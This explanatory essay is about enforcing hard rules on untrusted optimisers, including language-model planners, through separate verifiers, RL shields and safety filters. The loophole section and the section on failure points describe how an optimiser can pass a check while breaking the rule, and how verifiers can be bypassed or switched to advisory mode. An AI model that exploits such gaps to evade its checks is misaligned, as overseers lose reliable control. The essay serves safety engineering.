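# Keeping an optimiser within fixed rules by means of a separate verifier

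## An optimiser, a fixed rule and a separate check

An *optimiser* is any process that searches for a high-scoring output. Examples include a solver that schedules a power station, a route planner, an evolutionary algorithm that breeds programs and a trained language model that writes code. Many optimisers work under rules that allow no exception, however high the score. For example, a proof may contain no false step, and an aircraft must keep clear of other traffic. One way to enforce such a rule is to let the optimiser search freely and have a second component, the *verifier*, accept or reject each proposal before it takes effect. The optimiser cannot change the verifier. Engineers and mathematicians have built versions of this arrangement for power systems, aviation software, automated reasoning and the training of language models.

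With a separate verifier, people can trust the check instead of the optimiser. The optimiser is often a large program, and if it was produced by training, nobody may fully understand it. A verifier can be a few hundred lines long. If those lines are correct and no proposal can bypass them, a fault in the optimiser wastes money or time but doesn't break the rule. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the verifier's acceptance to guarantee that a proposal follows the rule, and the aim is to keep the optimiser out of it.

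### A battery that keeps a reserve for a hospital

In a simplified example, a battery holds 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts the hour full. It may discharge at most 3 kWh in any one hour, quickly or slowly, and must always keep 2 kWh for a hospital in case the grid fails. This reserve is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold at every step and that nobody may trade against the objective.

An optimiser decides how much power to sell at 1.00 per kWh. The operator has tried to protect the hospital by adding to the objective a penalty of 0.40 for each kWh missing from the reserve. Selling 2 kWh leaves the reserve whole and earns 2.00. Selling 3 kWh brings in 3.00 but leaves the reserve 1 kWh short, which reduces the total to 2.60 after the penalty. The optimiser therefore sells 3 kWh. It is working correctly, because the objective favours selling the hospital's reserved power whenever the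 price exceeds the penalty.

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. Write *p* for the price, *c* for the penalty and *s* for the amount sold. The objective is then

*p* × *s* − *c* × max(0, *s* − 2),

and the third kWh adds *p* − *c* to it. With *c* at 1.50 and *p* at 1.00, selling 3 earns only 1.50, so the optimiser stops at 2. Then an evening shortage pushes the price to 2.00. Selling 3 now earns 6.00 − 1.50 = 4.50, against 4.00 for selling 2, and the reserve goes again. Any fixed penalty gives way once the price passes it. Prices also tend to peak when power is scarce, which is a bad time for a hospital to have lost half its reserve.

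A separate check computes 4 − *s* and rejects the sale if the result is less than 2. The price isn't part of this calculation, so no price can change the outcome. The check therefore enforces a *hard constraint*, which excludes an option, whereas a *soft constraint* only penalises it.

A large enough penalty can protect the battery's reserve. If the market has a price cap of 5.00, a penalty of 6.00 keeps the reserve intact on every day the cap holds. Control engineers call a penalty exact when it makes the optimiser satisfy every constraint whenever that is possible. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, which deals with controllers that solve a new optimisation problem at each step, notes that a penalty that is too small may not be exact, while a very large one can cause problems of its own. The engineer therefore needs to know how large the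 penalty must be, which for the battery means knowing the highest price that will ever occur.

### Penalties in machine learning

The battery's penalty applies only to the shortfall. Machine learning developers often use a cruder method, in which they multiply the quantity they want to limit by a fixed coefficient and add the result to the loss, the number that training reduces. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, call this fixed weighted-sum penalisation and argue that it is often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, though they exempt penalties that apply only to the violation, like the battery's. In the battery example, the method they criticise would put a charge, *c*, on every kWh sold. The optimiser would then earn *p* − *c* on each kWh, so it would sell 3 when the price exceeded the charge and nothing when the price was lower. It could choose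 2, the right amount, only if the price and charge were equal, and then every other amount would score the same.

In their own example, which is nonlinear, no penalty coefficient gives the right answer. The task is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. Since cos *x* falls as *x* grows, the best admissible point is where sin *x* equals ε. The penalised version minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, a curve that arches upward, so its lowest point is always at an end of the range and never at the point where sin *x* equals ε. If *c* is below 1, the answer is π/2, where sin *x* is 1 and the rule is broken. If *c* is above 1, the answer is 0, where the rule holds but cos *x* is at its maximum.

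Ramirez and colleagues also trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed coefficients across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, and none hit the target. A method that raises the coefficient while the constraint is violated and lowers it when there is slack hit the target for 15 of 20 settings on the same grid. It reached 84% accuracy there, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed coefficient. They concede that a finer sweep might have found a coefficient that works, so the result is better evidence that tuning is laborious than that it is impossible.

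The argument about accountability carries over best to the battery. People can check and dispute a rule like "Keep 2 kWh", and changing the 2 to a 1 visibly relaxes it. Lowering a penalty from 1.50 to 1.20 also relaxes the rule on some evenings, but it looks like routine adjustment.

Penalties can still be the right choice. If the operator would merely prefer not to wear out the cells, a small penalty per kWh expresses that preference well, whereas a hard limit would impose a cutoff that the operator doesn't need. A constraint applied during training doesn't replace a verifier because, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data. The verifier checks each proposal as it arrives, and it works the same way whether or not the optimiser was given the rule. Giving the optimiser the rule is still sensible, since otherwise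 it will waste time on plans that the verifier rejects.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

The battery check takes one subtraction. A small verifier can often judge the work of a powerful search on harder problems too, though this is less obvious, because recognising a solution may take far less effort than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the everyday example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but checking a filled grid is trivial.

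Factoring, the task of splitting a number into smaller numbers that multiply to give it, is the standard mathematical case. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, reported that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

The mathematician Eric Temple Bell later wrote that the search took Cole "three years of Sundays", though Corry warns in *Hunting Prime Numbers* that Bell seems to be the only source for this. However long it took, a patient reader can confirm the result with one long multiplication.

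The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them widens as the number grows. On 3 September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted 130 digits on X, followed by "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from a list of challenges that the company RSA Security began publishing in 1991. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the search used about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, which Lu valued at roughly $414,000. Checking the answer takes a single division. When Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* covered the announcement, Lu had said only, probably joking, that he used pencil and paper, but the answer could be checked without knowing his method. Cook prints both factors in *New RSA number factored*, so anyone can multiply them and compare the product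 with RSA-260.

Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. In late November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast method, but the Anthropic paper that set off much of the alarm did not concern RSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. A fast method would remove the contrast between the effort of finding factors and the effort of checking them, but the check would work as well as before.

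Lu's number is a *certificate*, which is evidence supplied with an answer that lets a small program check the answer without repeating the search. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes the general form. A program receives an input *x* and returns an output *y* with a witness *w*, the paper's term for the certificate. A checker accepts *x*, *y* and *w* exactly when *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*. If the checker accepts, the user can rely on *y* even if the program has bugs. If it rejects, either *y* is wrong or *y* is correct but *w* fails to prove it.

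Some software developers have adopted certificates after releasing faulty code. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) recounts how early releases of one library contained a faulty planarity test. Such a test decides whether a network of points and lines can be drawn on paper with no lines crossing, and this one declared some planar networks non-planar. Around 1995 the developers reimplemented all the library's algorithms so that each answer came with a certificate. After that, a wrong answer could go unnoticed only if the checker also failed to reject its certificate.

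Two words describe how good a checker is. A *sound* verifier never accepts a violation, and a *complete* one never rejects a valid output. Suppose a checker of Cole's result compared only final digits: 1 times 7 ends in 7, and so does the big number. The checker would never reject a correct pair, so it is complete, but it would also pass an enormous number of wrong pairs. Each of those is a *false accept*, an output that the verifier passes although it breaks the intended rule. (Usage varies. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier* applies the two words to the finding of faults, so that a complete verifier there is one that finds every fault, which is soundness in the sense used here.)

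Even the full multiplication checks only what someone has specified. It accepts 1 times the number itself, a correct but useless factorisation, unless the rule excludes it. It also doesn't show that the factors are prime. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) points out that primality is a further claim with its own certificates.

Checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. Wei observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. Cook adds that it is usually harder to show that no solution exists than to show that one does, since a failed search may not have been thorough enough. Some problems do have certificates of infeasibility, however, and logic solvers can now support the answer "impossible" with a proof that a machine can check.

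No program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A designer can partly avoid this problem by requiring the optimiser to submit a short proof of stopping with each program. The verifier rejects every program that lacks one, including some that do stop. The designer accepts this loss of completeness to keep soundness.

The hospital's rule that the battery never drops below 2 kWh is hard to verify for the same reason as the claim that no solution exists. The rule must hold at every moment of the hour, so one good reading doesn't show that it was kept.

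### When the demands conflict

Suppose the operator has also signed a contract to deliver 3 kWh within the hour, but the battery can spare only 2 kWh. If the verifier can only reject plans, the operator is left with a rejected plan and an unmet contract. The system therefore needs a *resolution strategy*, a settled way of acting when its demands conflict, and there are four to choose from.

The system can relax a soft constraint. If the contract is soft, the battery delivers 2 kWh and the operator compensates the buyer for the third. Relaxing the reserve instead would be dangerous, yet control engineers often soften limits of that kind, which apply to the system's state. *Robust stability properties of soft constrained MPC* notes that hard limits can be overly cautious, or impossible to meet after a disturbance, and describes a softened controller that still behaves optimally whenever the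 limits can be met. That is reasonable for room temperature, but it would again leave the hospital's reserve protected only by a penalty.

The system can repair the plan by altering it until it passes. In this example, the battery delivers 2 kWh and the operator buys the third kWh from another supplier, who sends it straight to the customer. The verifier checks the repaired plan like any other, so the repair software needs no more trust than the optimiser does.

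When the verifier rejects a proposal, the system can hand over to a *fallback*, a trusted action or controller. For the battery, this might be a simple routine that delivers 1 kWh and stops. It earns less than a clever plan would, but somebody examined it in advance.

Or the system can refuse, deliver nothing and report the conflict to a person.

| Strategy | Delivered to the buyer | Left in the battery | Admissible? |
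|---|---|---|---|
| Relax the reserve | 3 kWh | 1 kWh | No |
| Relax the contract | 2 kWh | 2 kWh | Yes |
| Repair: buy 1 kWh elsewhere | 3 kWh | 2 kWh | Yes |
| Hand over to the backup | 1 kWh | 3 kWh | Yes |
| Refuse | 0 kWh | 4 kWh | Yes |

The operator may choose by cost, but only among the options that leave the reserve intact. Repair is the cheapest of these if another supplier has power to sell.

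Refusing an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. An idle battery harms nobody, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. Even the battery may not always have a safe way to do nothing. Suppose it leaks 0.1 kWh an hour and no power is on sale next hour. Selling 2 kWh now obeys the rule, but in an hour the charge will unavoidably fall to 1.9 kWh and break it. A check that considers only the next step will allow actions that lead to such dead ends, which is why the shields that engineers put around learning agents look further ahead.

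### A loophole in the check

This example leaves out the contract and returns to the price of 1.00. The verifier reads the battery's charge only at the end of each hour. Early in one hour, the optimiser sells 3 kWh for 3.00, which leaves the hospital with a reserve of 1 kWh. In the last minutes, the market price falls to 0.70 and the optimiser buys 1 kWh back. The battery ends the hour with exactly 2 kWh, so the verifier accepts the plan. The plan earns 2.30, compared with 2.00 for one that keeps 2 kWh in reserve throughout.

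This is a *loophole*, a set of plans that break the intended rule, that the verifier accepts, and that the search can reach. The optimiser can find it without knowing anything about hospitals or verifiers, because it compares plans that pass and this one earns more. The loophole may have gone unused for months. If the price stays at 1.00 all hour, selling 3 and buying 1 back earns 2.00, the same as selling 2, so the optimiser has no reason to prefer it. The gain is 1.00 minus the buy-back price, so it appears on the first day that price falls below 1.00. A long record without violations would have been little evidence of what would happen on that day.

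Wei writes that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized", and he means it hopefully, because AI systems can train against a checker and improve wherever one exists. The battery shows the drawback. The optimiser gets better at passing the check, and wherever the check has a gap, the optimiser can pass it while breaking the rule.

The operator could close this gap by capping sales at 2 kWh in any hour that starts with a full battery, and ignoring purchases. The charge then can't fall below 2 kWh, so long as sales are the only drain. But the new check is incomplete, because it rejects some safe plans. If cheap power became available mid-hour, the optimiser might sell 2 kWh, buy 1 and sell 1 more without using the reserve, but the cap would forbid this. Continuous metering would allow that plan and still catch the bad one, but it would require a better meter and more software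 to trust.

### Four places where the design can fail

The *specification* is the written or formal statement of the rule that the verifier checks, and it may differ from what people meant. If the rule in the operator's document is "2 kWh at the end of each hour", the verifier in the last example worked correctly and the document was wrong. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, thinks it far more likely that someone has proved the wrong thing than that a proof-checking program has missed an error. He recalls formally verified collision-avoidance software that he examined while working for Amazon's drone programme. Its guarantee held if two objects flew at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, and he points out that nobody would need collision avoidance under those conditions. There may also be no single right specification. Keles, writing about how people verify software,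 doubts that any two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system.

The verifier's check is only as reliable as the readings it receives. If the document requires a rule to hold at every moment but the meter reports once an hour, the rule is right but the readings are too infrequent to check it. A drifting sensor also undermines the check if it shows 2.0 when the cells hold 1.7. If the optimiser's own software relays the readings, that software becomes part of the trusted base, and the verifier is no longer separate from the optimiser.

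The verifier's code can also be wrong. A routine that rounds to the nearest whole kWh will pass a charge of 1.6. The two main defences are to keep the checker so simple that its correctness is easy to see, or to prove it correct. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) takes the first approach, using brute force and no sophisticated data structures in the most complicated parts of its checker. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* takes the second, because simplicity does not prove that a checker is correct. Cook points out that a false result gets through only if the faulty proof is wrong in just the way that exploits an unknown error in the checker. That is reassuring when mistakes are random, but much less so when an optimiser submits thousands of proposals and keeps whatever passes, because the process is then effectively a search for the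 error.

The last part is the process that requires everyone to use the verifier. Permissions and wiring prevent the optimiser from changing the verifier, and the verifier's own checks cannot establish that they do. A manager may switch the verifier to advisory mode for one evening during a price spike. An engineer may edit the 2 to a 1, intending to change it back. If the inverter, the device that moves power in and out of the battery, also takes orders from a maintenance terminal, anyone at that terminal can sell the hospital's reserve without the verifier receiving a plan to check.

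## Shields that block unsafe actions by a learning agent

Moving machines are always at risk of reaching a dead end like the leaking battery's, so their verifier must intervene while a safe way out still exists.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* sets out the *Simplex architecture*, which combines a complex, high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

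Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. A fast sorting program that nobody can verify runs alongside a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the list only through a verified routine, which stops it from adding, deleting or altering items. Without this restriction, it could return an empty list, which counts as sorted. The system then checks the order in one pass through the list. If the order is wrong, or the fast program runs out of time, the system uses bubble sort's answer.

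Steering commands are harder to check than sorted lists because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha therefore checks only whether the command would leave the system within its stability margin, where the simple controller can keep it under control. The system still carries out a clumsy command if it passes this test. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software is new and complex. Its secondary controller is based on control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft should always fly within the range that this controller can handle.

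Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) fits the same pattern, with the pilot as the unverified controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last instant. Two of its requirements, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, are that it must prevent ground collisions and should activate only when necessary.

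In one recorded case, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during manoeuvres that reached 8.4 g (The Aviationist, *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot*, 2016). The jet went into a steep descent. Auto GCAS rolled it upright and began to pull up as the pilot came round.

Lockheed Martin credits the ground-collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of its Israeli division repeated those figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Air Force Research Laboratory had already counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved by July 2020, so either saves have become rarer or the total is out of date.

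These totals come from the system's developers and count only successes, not needless interventions or crashes that the system failed to prevent. Some of the saved pilots might also have survived without it. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 without the system, and the aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before the pilot recovered after repeated calls from a wingman. Even so, a dozen recoveries in service are stronger evidence than a simulation could give.

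The safety of Auto GCAS depends on its inputs as well as its software, and AFRL notes that it relies on GPS and a terrain database. After another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, the former instructor Huang Yang-te warned against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system needs data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. The designers also deliberately let pilots override the system.

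### Why checking the next state is not enough

"The last instant" has to mean the last instant at which pulling up can still prevent a crash. A verifier that checks only whether the next state is a crash will often act too late.

A vehicle is 2 cells from a wall and moving at speed 1. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it the same, and it then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. If it accelerates to 2, it ends up right at the wall without hitting it, so a check of only the next state allows the move. But on the following step it can slow only to 1, so it must hit the wall.

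The remedy is to find all such doomed states in advance. Start with the set of all safe states, here those in which the vehicle has not hit the wall. Then go through the set and keep only the states that have some action whose every possible successor is still in the set. Repeat until a round removes nothing. In symbols, *W*₀ is the set of safe states, and

*W*ₙ₊₁ = { *s* in *W*ₙ : some action *a* takes *s* only to states in *W*ₙ }.

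Mathematicians call the final set a *fixed point* because another round would leave it unchanged. The process must end if there are finitely many states, because every round but the last removes at least one.

The table shows the result for distances of 0 to 3 cells and speeds of 0 to 3.

| Speed | At the wall | 1 cell away | 2 cells away | 3 cells away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
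| 1 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | Out in round 1 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | Out in round 1 | Out in round 1 | Out in round 2 | Kept |

Round 1 removes the three states from which every action leads straight to a crash. It keeps the state "2 cells away, speed 3", because the vehicle can slow to 2 and reach the wall without hitting it. That action leads to the state "at the wall, speed 2", which round 1 removed, so round 2 removes "2 cells away, speed 3" as well. Round 3 removes nothing, which leaves 12 of the 16 states.

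The verifier can now look up its decisions. At 2 cells and speed 1, it blocks acceleration, because that leads to a state outside the set, and allows the other two actions. Checking several steps of a plan at once would also catch this case, but the fixed point covers every future step.

Requiring every possible successor to be safe can be too strict when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Suppose the brakes sometimes fail to slow the vehicle. In the worst case they fail every time, so the computation removes every state in which the vehicle is moving, and a parked vehicle has to stay parked. This is sound but useless. One alternative is to accept a small probability of failure.

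### Shields around a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It needs to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, which is dangerous if one of them could crash a car. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed placing a verifier, which they call a *shield*, between the agent and its environment during and after training.

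A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the agent's choice and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe action. The agent can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield then selects the first safe one.

Computing the shield requires a specification and an *abstraction*, a simplified model of how the environment can behave. The abstraction may leave out everything irrelevant to safety, but it must include every behaviour that the real environment can show. Alshiekh and colleagues then set up a *safety game*. At each turn the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system picks an action. The system loses if the specification is ever broken. The states from which it can always avoid losing form its *winning region*,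 which the fixed-point computation finds.

One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and the shield it produces forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second, with no outflow, would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, but from 94 to the forbidden 100. Nobody had to work out this limit by hand, because it follows from the rule and the flow rates.

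Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. In this sense the shield is sound and complete with respect to its model.

They tested shields in four simulated settings:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. In a 9-by-9 grid it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, and in a 15-by-9 grid it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded agents ever received negative rewards. In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the top score, while a shielded agent did.
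- **A car.** The car moved 3 pixels per step around a block and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded one never crashed and learned faster.
- **The Atari game *Seaquest*.** The rules were to surface before oxygen ran out, and not to surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's performance unchanged.
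- **The water tank.** Agents with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones got there much sooner.

At least in the grid worlds, shielding speeds up learning because when the shield corrects an action, the agent can learn about both the rejected action and its replacement. The safety results are less surprising, because the shields in the grid worlds had exact models of their environments. In *Seaquest*, the agent had to work from screen images, while the shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator. The experiments show that shielding can add little overhead and be compatible with learning, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the model or the readings are wrong.

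### Control barrier functions

A real car's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list all its states in a table. Control engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead. *h*(*x*) is a number that measures the safety margin in state *x*, and the safe states are those where *h* is at least 0. The state changes at a rate of *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command to the motors or brakes. The requirement is that every safe state has some available command that satisfies

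∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

The left-hand side is the rate at which the margin changes. On the right, *α* is an increasing function that is 0 when the margin is 0. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all at the boundary. A system that starts in the safe set and always obeys the inequality stays there, a property engineers call *forward invariance*.

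*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, a 2016 paper written with cars in mind, builds such inequalities into a small optimisation problem that the controller solves as it runs. In the common safety-filter version, written out in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), the filter takes the main controller's command and finds the closest command that satisfies the inequality. Like a post-posed shield, it leaves the original command unchanged if it is already acceptable.

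Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s². At speed *v* it needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, so a suitable margin is its distance from the wall minus *v*²/10. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 12 metres from the wall, the margin is 2 metres. If *α* multiplies the margin by 1 per second, the inequality means the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the multiplier is 5 per second, the car may coast but not accelerate. Both settings keep it safe, and both require full braking when the margin reaches 0. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) makes this adjustment possible in filters built from a precomputed safe set, which typically intervene only at the set's boundary. The paper also offers a learned approximation that runs faster, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

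The filter fails when no available command satisfies the inequality. On a wet road, for example, the same car might brake at only 3 m/s², but at zero margin the filter would require 5 m/s². *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, a recent preprint by Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), addresses such conflicts between safety and actuator limits. For linear systems with suitably simple safety limits, it gives certificates that the filter will always find an admissible command within a given region.

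A filter can also keep a system safe but stop it from doing its job. For example, when a robot heading straight for a target reaches a round pillar in its way, the closest safe command to "go forward" may be "stand still", and the robot stays there for good. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses this kind of unwanted resting point, along with endless loops and unbounded paths.

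### When the model is wrong

The wet road illustrates the main objection to all these methods: a shield is only as reliable as its model of the environment. In the tank example, a valve that lets in 3 litres a second would break the guarantee. The shield would allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank would overflow within three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction treats any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the system, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. They call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because, if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, something has to specify how.

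A shield can be designed with room for error. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a slightly enlarged version of its safe set. An engineer who knows how large the disturbances can be could therefore set the shield's limit slightly inside the real one.

Another approach is to learn the model from data while tracking its uncertainty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preprint, points out that single best estimates of the model's probabilities contain statistical errors that compromise the shield's guarantee. Its shield instead uses a set of possible models and assumes that an adversary picks the worst one. The paper proves that the shield admits exactly the policies that are safe under that assumption, and that it is safe in the real environment with high confidence.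 The second result still depends on the assumptions behind the statistics.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, a 2025 preprint, explicitly limits the risk of learning. The shield begins with cautious bounds on unknown quantities and narrows them as measurements arrive, which lets the agent act more boldly. Each update uses up part of a fixed safety budget, and when the budget is gone, the bounds stay as they are. The total risk is at most the budget per episode times the number of training episodes. With a budget of one in a million, for example, 10,000 episodes would carry a risk of at most 1%. This guarantee holds only if the environment fits the shield's general form.

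A third preprint, *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes how a shield may block useful actions or prevent the system from ever reaching its goal if the shield's assumptions turn out to be false after deployment. Its method detects the broken assumption and rewrites the specification while the system runs. This could keep a robot working, but the rewriting software then becomes part of the trusted base, because a bad repair could permit what the original rule forbade.

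In two papers from 2026, shields improved agents' results but did not remove all risk. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents only on data collected beforehand. At every dataset size, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better on average than the typical run without one. In one of four benchmarks, however, the shielded agents began with average scores slightly below zero, which in that setup means some chance of reaching an unsafe state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield as the agent explores. Across 21 configurations, each run 100 times, shields made the agents significantly safer. In an aircraft simulation, though, the adaptive method earned slightly more reward by taking slightly more risk, which an agent has reason to do when its shield permits risks that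 increase reward.

The model also has to match what the agent's sensors report. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) handles uncertain perception with a shield that accounts for a set of states the agent might be in. However, the shield grows exponentially with the number of categories the perception system can report.

### When the agent relies on the shield

The other objection is that an agent trained behind a shield may never learn to be safe by itself. When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer must decide what reward to give the action the agent chose. If that action gets the reward earned by its safe replacement, the agent has no reason to avoid it. If it gets a punishment instead, the agent learns to avoid it, but with no guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield must stay on after training.

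A preemptive shield can cause the same problem. Suppose the vehicle near the wall loses 1 point per step until it parks, and its learning algorithm starts by valuing every action at 0. The actions it tries soon get negative values. The shield always blocks acceleration toward the wall, so that action keeps its value of 0 and would look like the best option if the shield were removed.

Designers usually treat the shield as a permanent part of the system, so there is an advantage to training the agent with it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents shielded during training with agents given a shield only afterwards, on simulated systems that included cruise control and an oil pump. The agents trained with a shield learned a near-optimal strategy within its limits. A shield added later could conflict with the strategy an agent had already learned, and its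 corrections could then harm performance more. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that a shield added at deployment may force safe but poor actions, and proposes a predictive design to reduce the problem.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* allows for discarding the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, but also describes keeping it as a monitor, particularly when the policy has no safety guarantee of its own. Training an agent behind a shield, then switching the shield off and counting the violations, would directly measure how much the agent depends on it. The 2026 offline experiments compare methods that use a shield with methods that don't, so they don't measure this dependence.

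An agent's dependence on its shield can cause problems even if the shield stays on permanently, because engineers may need to change the shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the first update to the model usually produces a very different shield, so the agent effectively faces a different environment. A correction that makes the shield more accurate can therefore leave the agent with habits that suited the old shield.

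## Power scheduling by an untrusted planner

A shield's fallback is usually quick to compute, such as a simple controller or an emergency pull-up. In power scheduling, the trusted fallback is an optimisation solver, which may be the slowest part of the system. Grid operators must decide in advance which power stations will run in each hour, a problem called *unit commitment*. Each station has a minimum and a maximum output, and one that has just shut down may have to stay off for several hours. The solver can find a schedule that respects these limits, but it may need many seconds for each decision. A language model can draft a schedule much faster, but without any guarantee that it obeys the limits.

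Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, describe a way to use such drafts without trusting them. The paper is a recent preprint, and it calls the method Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance. The method runs as a loop:

1. An untrusted source, such as a language model, drafts the next few actions.
2. A trusted verifier simulates the actions in order and stops at the first one that breaks a constraint.
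3. A cost test looks at the prefixes (opening stretches) of the draft that survive and picks the longest one that isn't too expensive.
4. The system carries out that prefix and asks for a new draft. If no prefix passes, a trusted solver supplies one action, and the loop starts again.

The idea comes from speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts several words and a larger one checks them all in one pass. *Speculative Actions* applies a similar idea to AI agents, which commit to a predicted action only when it matches what the slower system would have done. Zhou and colleagues' method also accepts drafts that differ from the solver's choice, if they are safe and cost little more. It therefore tests safety and cost separately, because a plan can pass either test and fail the other.

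### The acceptance test on a small battery

Write *s*₀ for the current state, *s*ₖ for the state after the first *k* drafted actions, and *g*ₖ for what those actions cost. *V̂*(*s*) is an estimate of the cost of finishing the day from state *s* if the solver makes every remaining decision. The tolerance *τ* is a small fraction that the operator chooses. The system may accept the first *k* actions if they are safe and

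*g*ₖ + *V̂*(*s*ₖ) ≤ *V̂*(*s*₀) + *τ* |*V̂*(*s*₀)|.

The cost of the drafted actions, plus the estimated cost of finishing from the state they lead to, may exceed the estimated cost of finishing from the current state by at most the tolerance.

The battery holds 4 kWh, starts full and must keep 2 kWh for the hospital. It now also helps to supply a building that uses 2 kWh an hour, buys the rest from the grid and can't sell power back. The price per kWh is 1.00 in the first hour, then 2.00, 2.50 and 4.00. The best plan uses the spare 2 kWh in the last hour, which brings the day's cost to 11.00. The draft discharges nothing in the first hour and 1 kWh in each of the next three. The table assumes that the cost estimate is exact.

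| Actions taken | Charge left | Spent so far | Cost of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 kWh | 2.00 | 9.00 | 11.00 |
| 2 | 3 kWh | 4.00 | 7.50 | 11.50 |
| 3 | 2 kWh | 6.50 | 8.00 | 14.50 |
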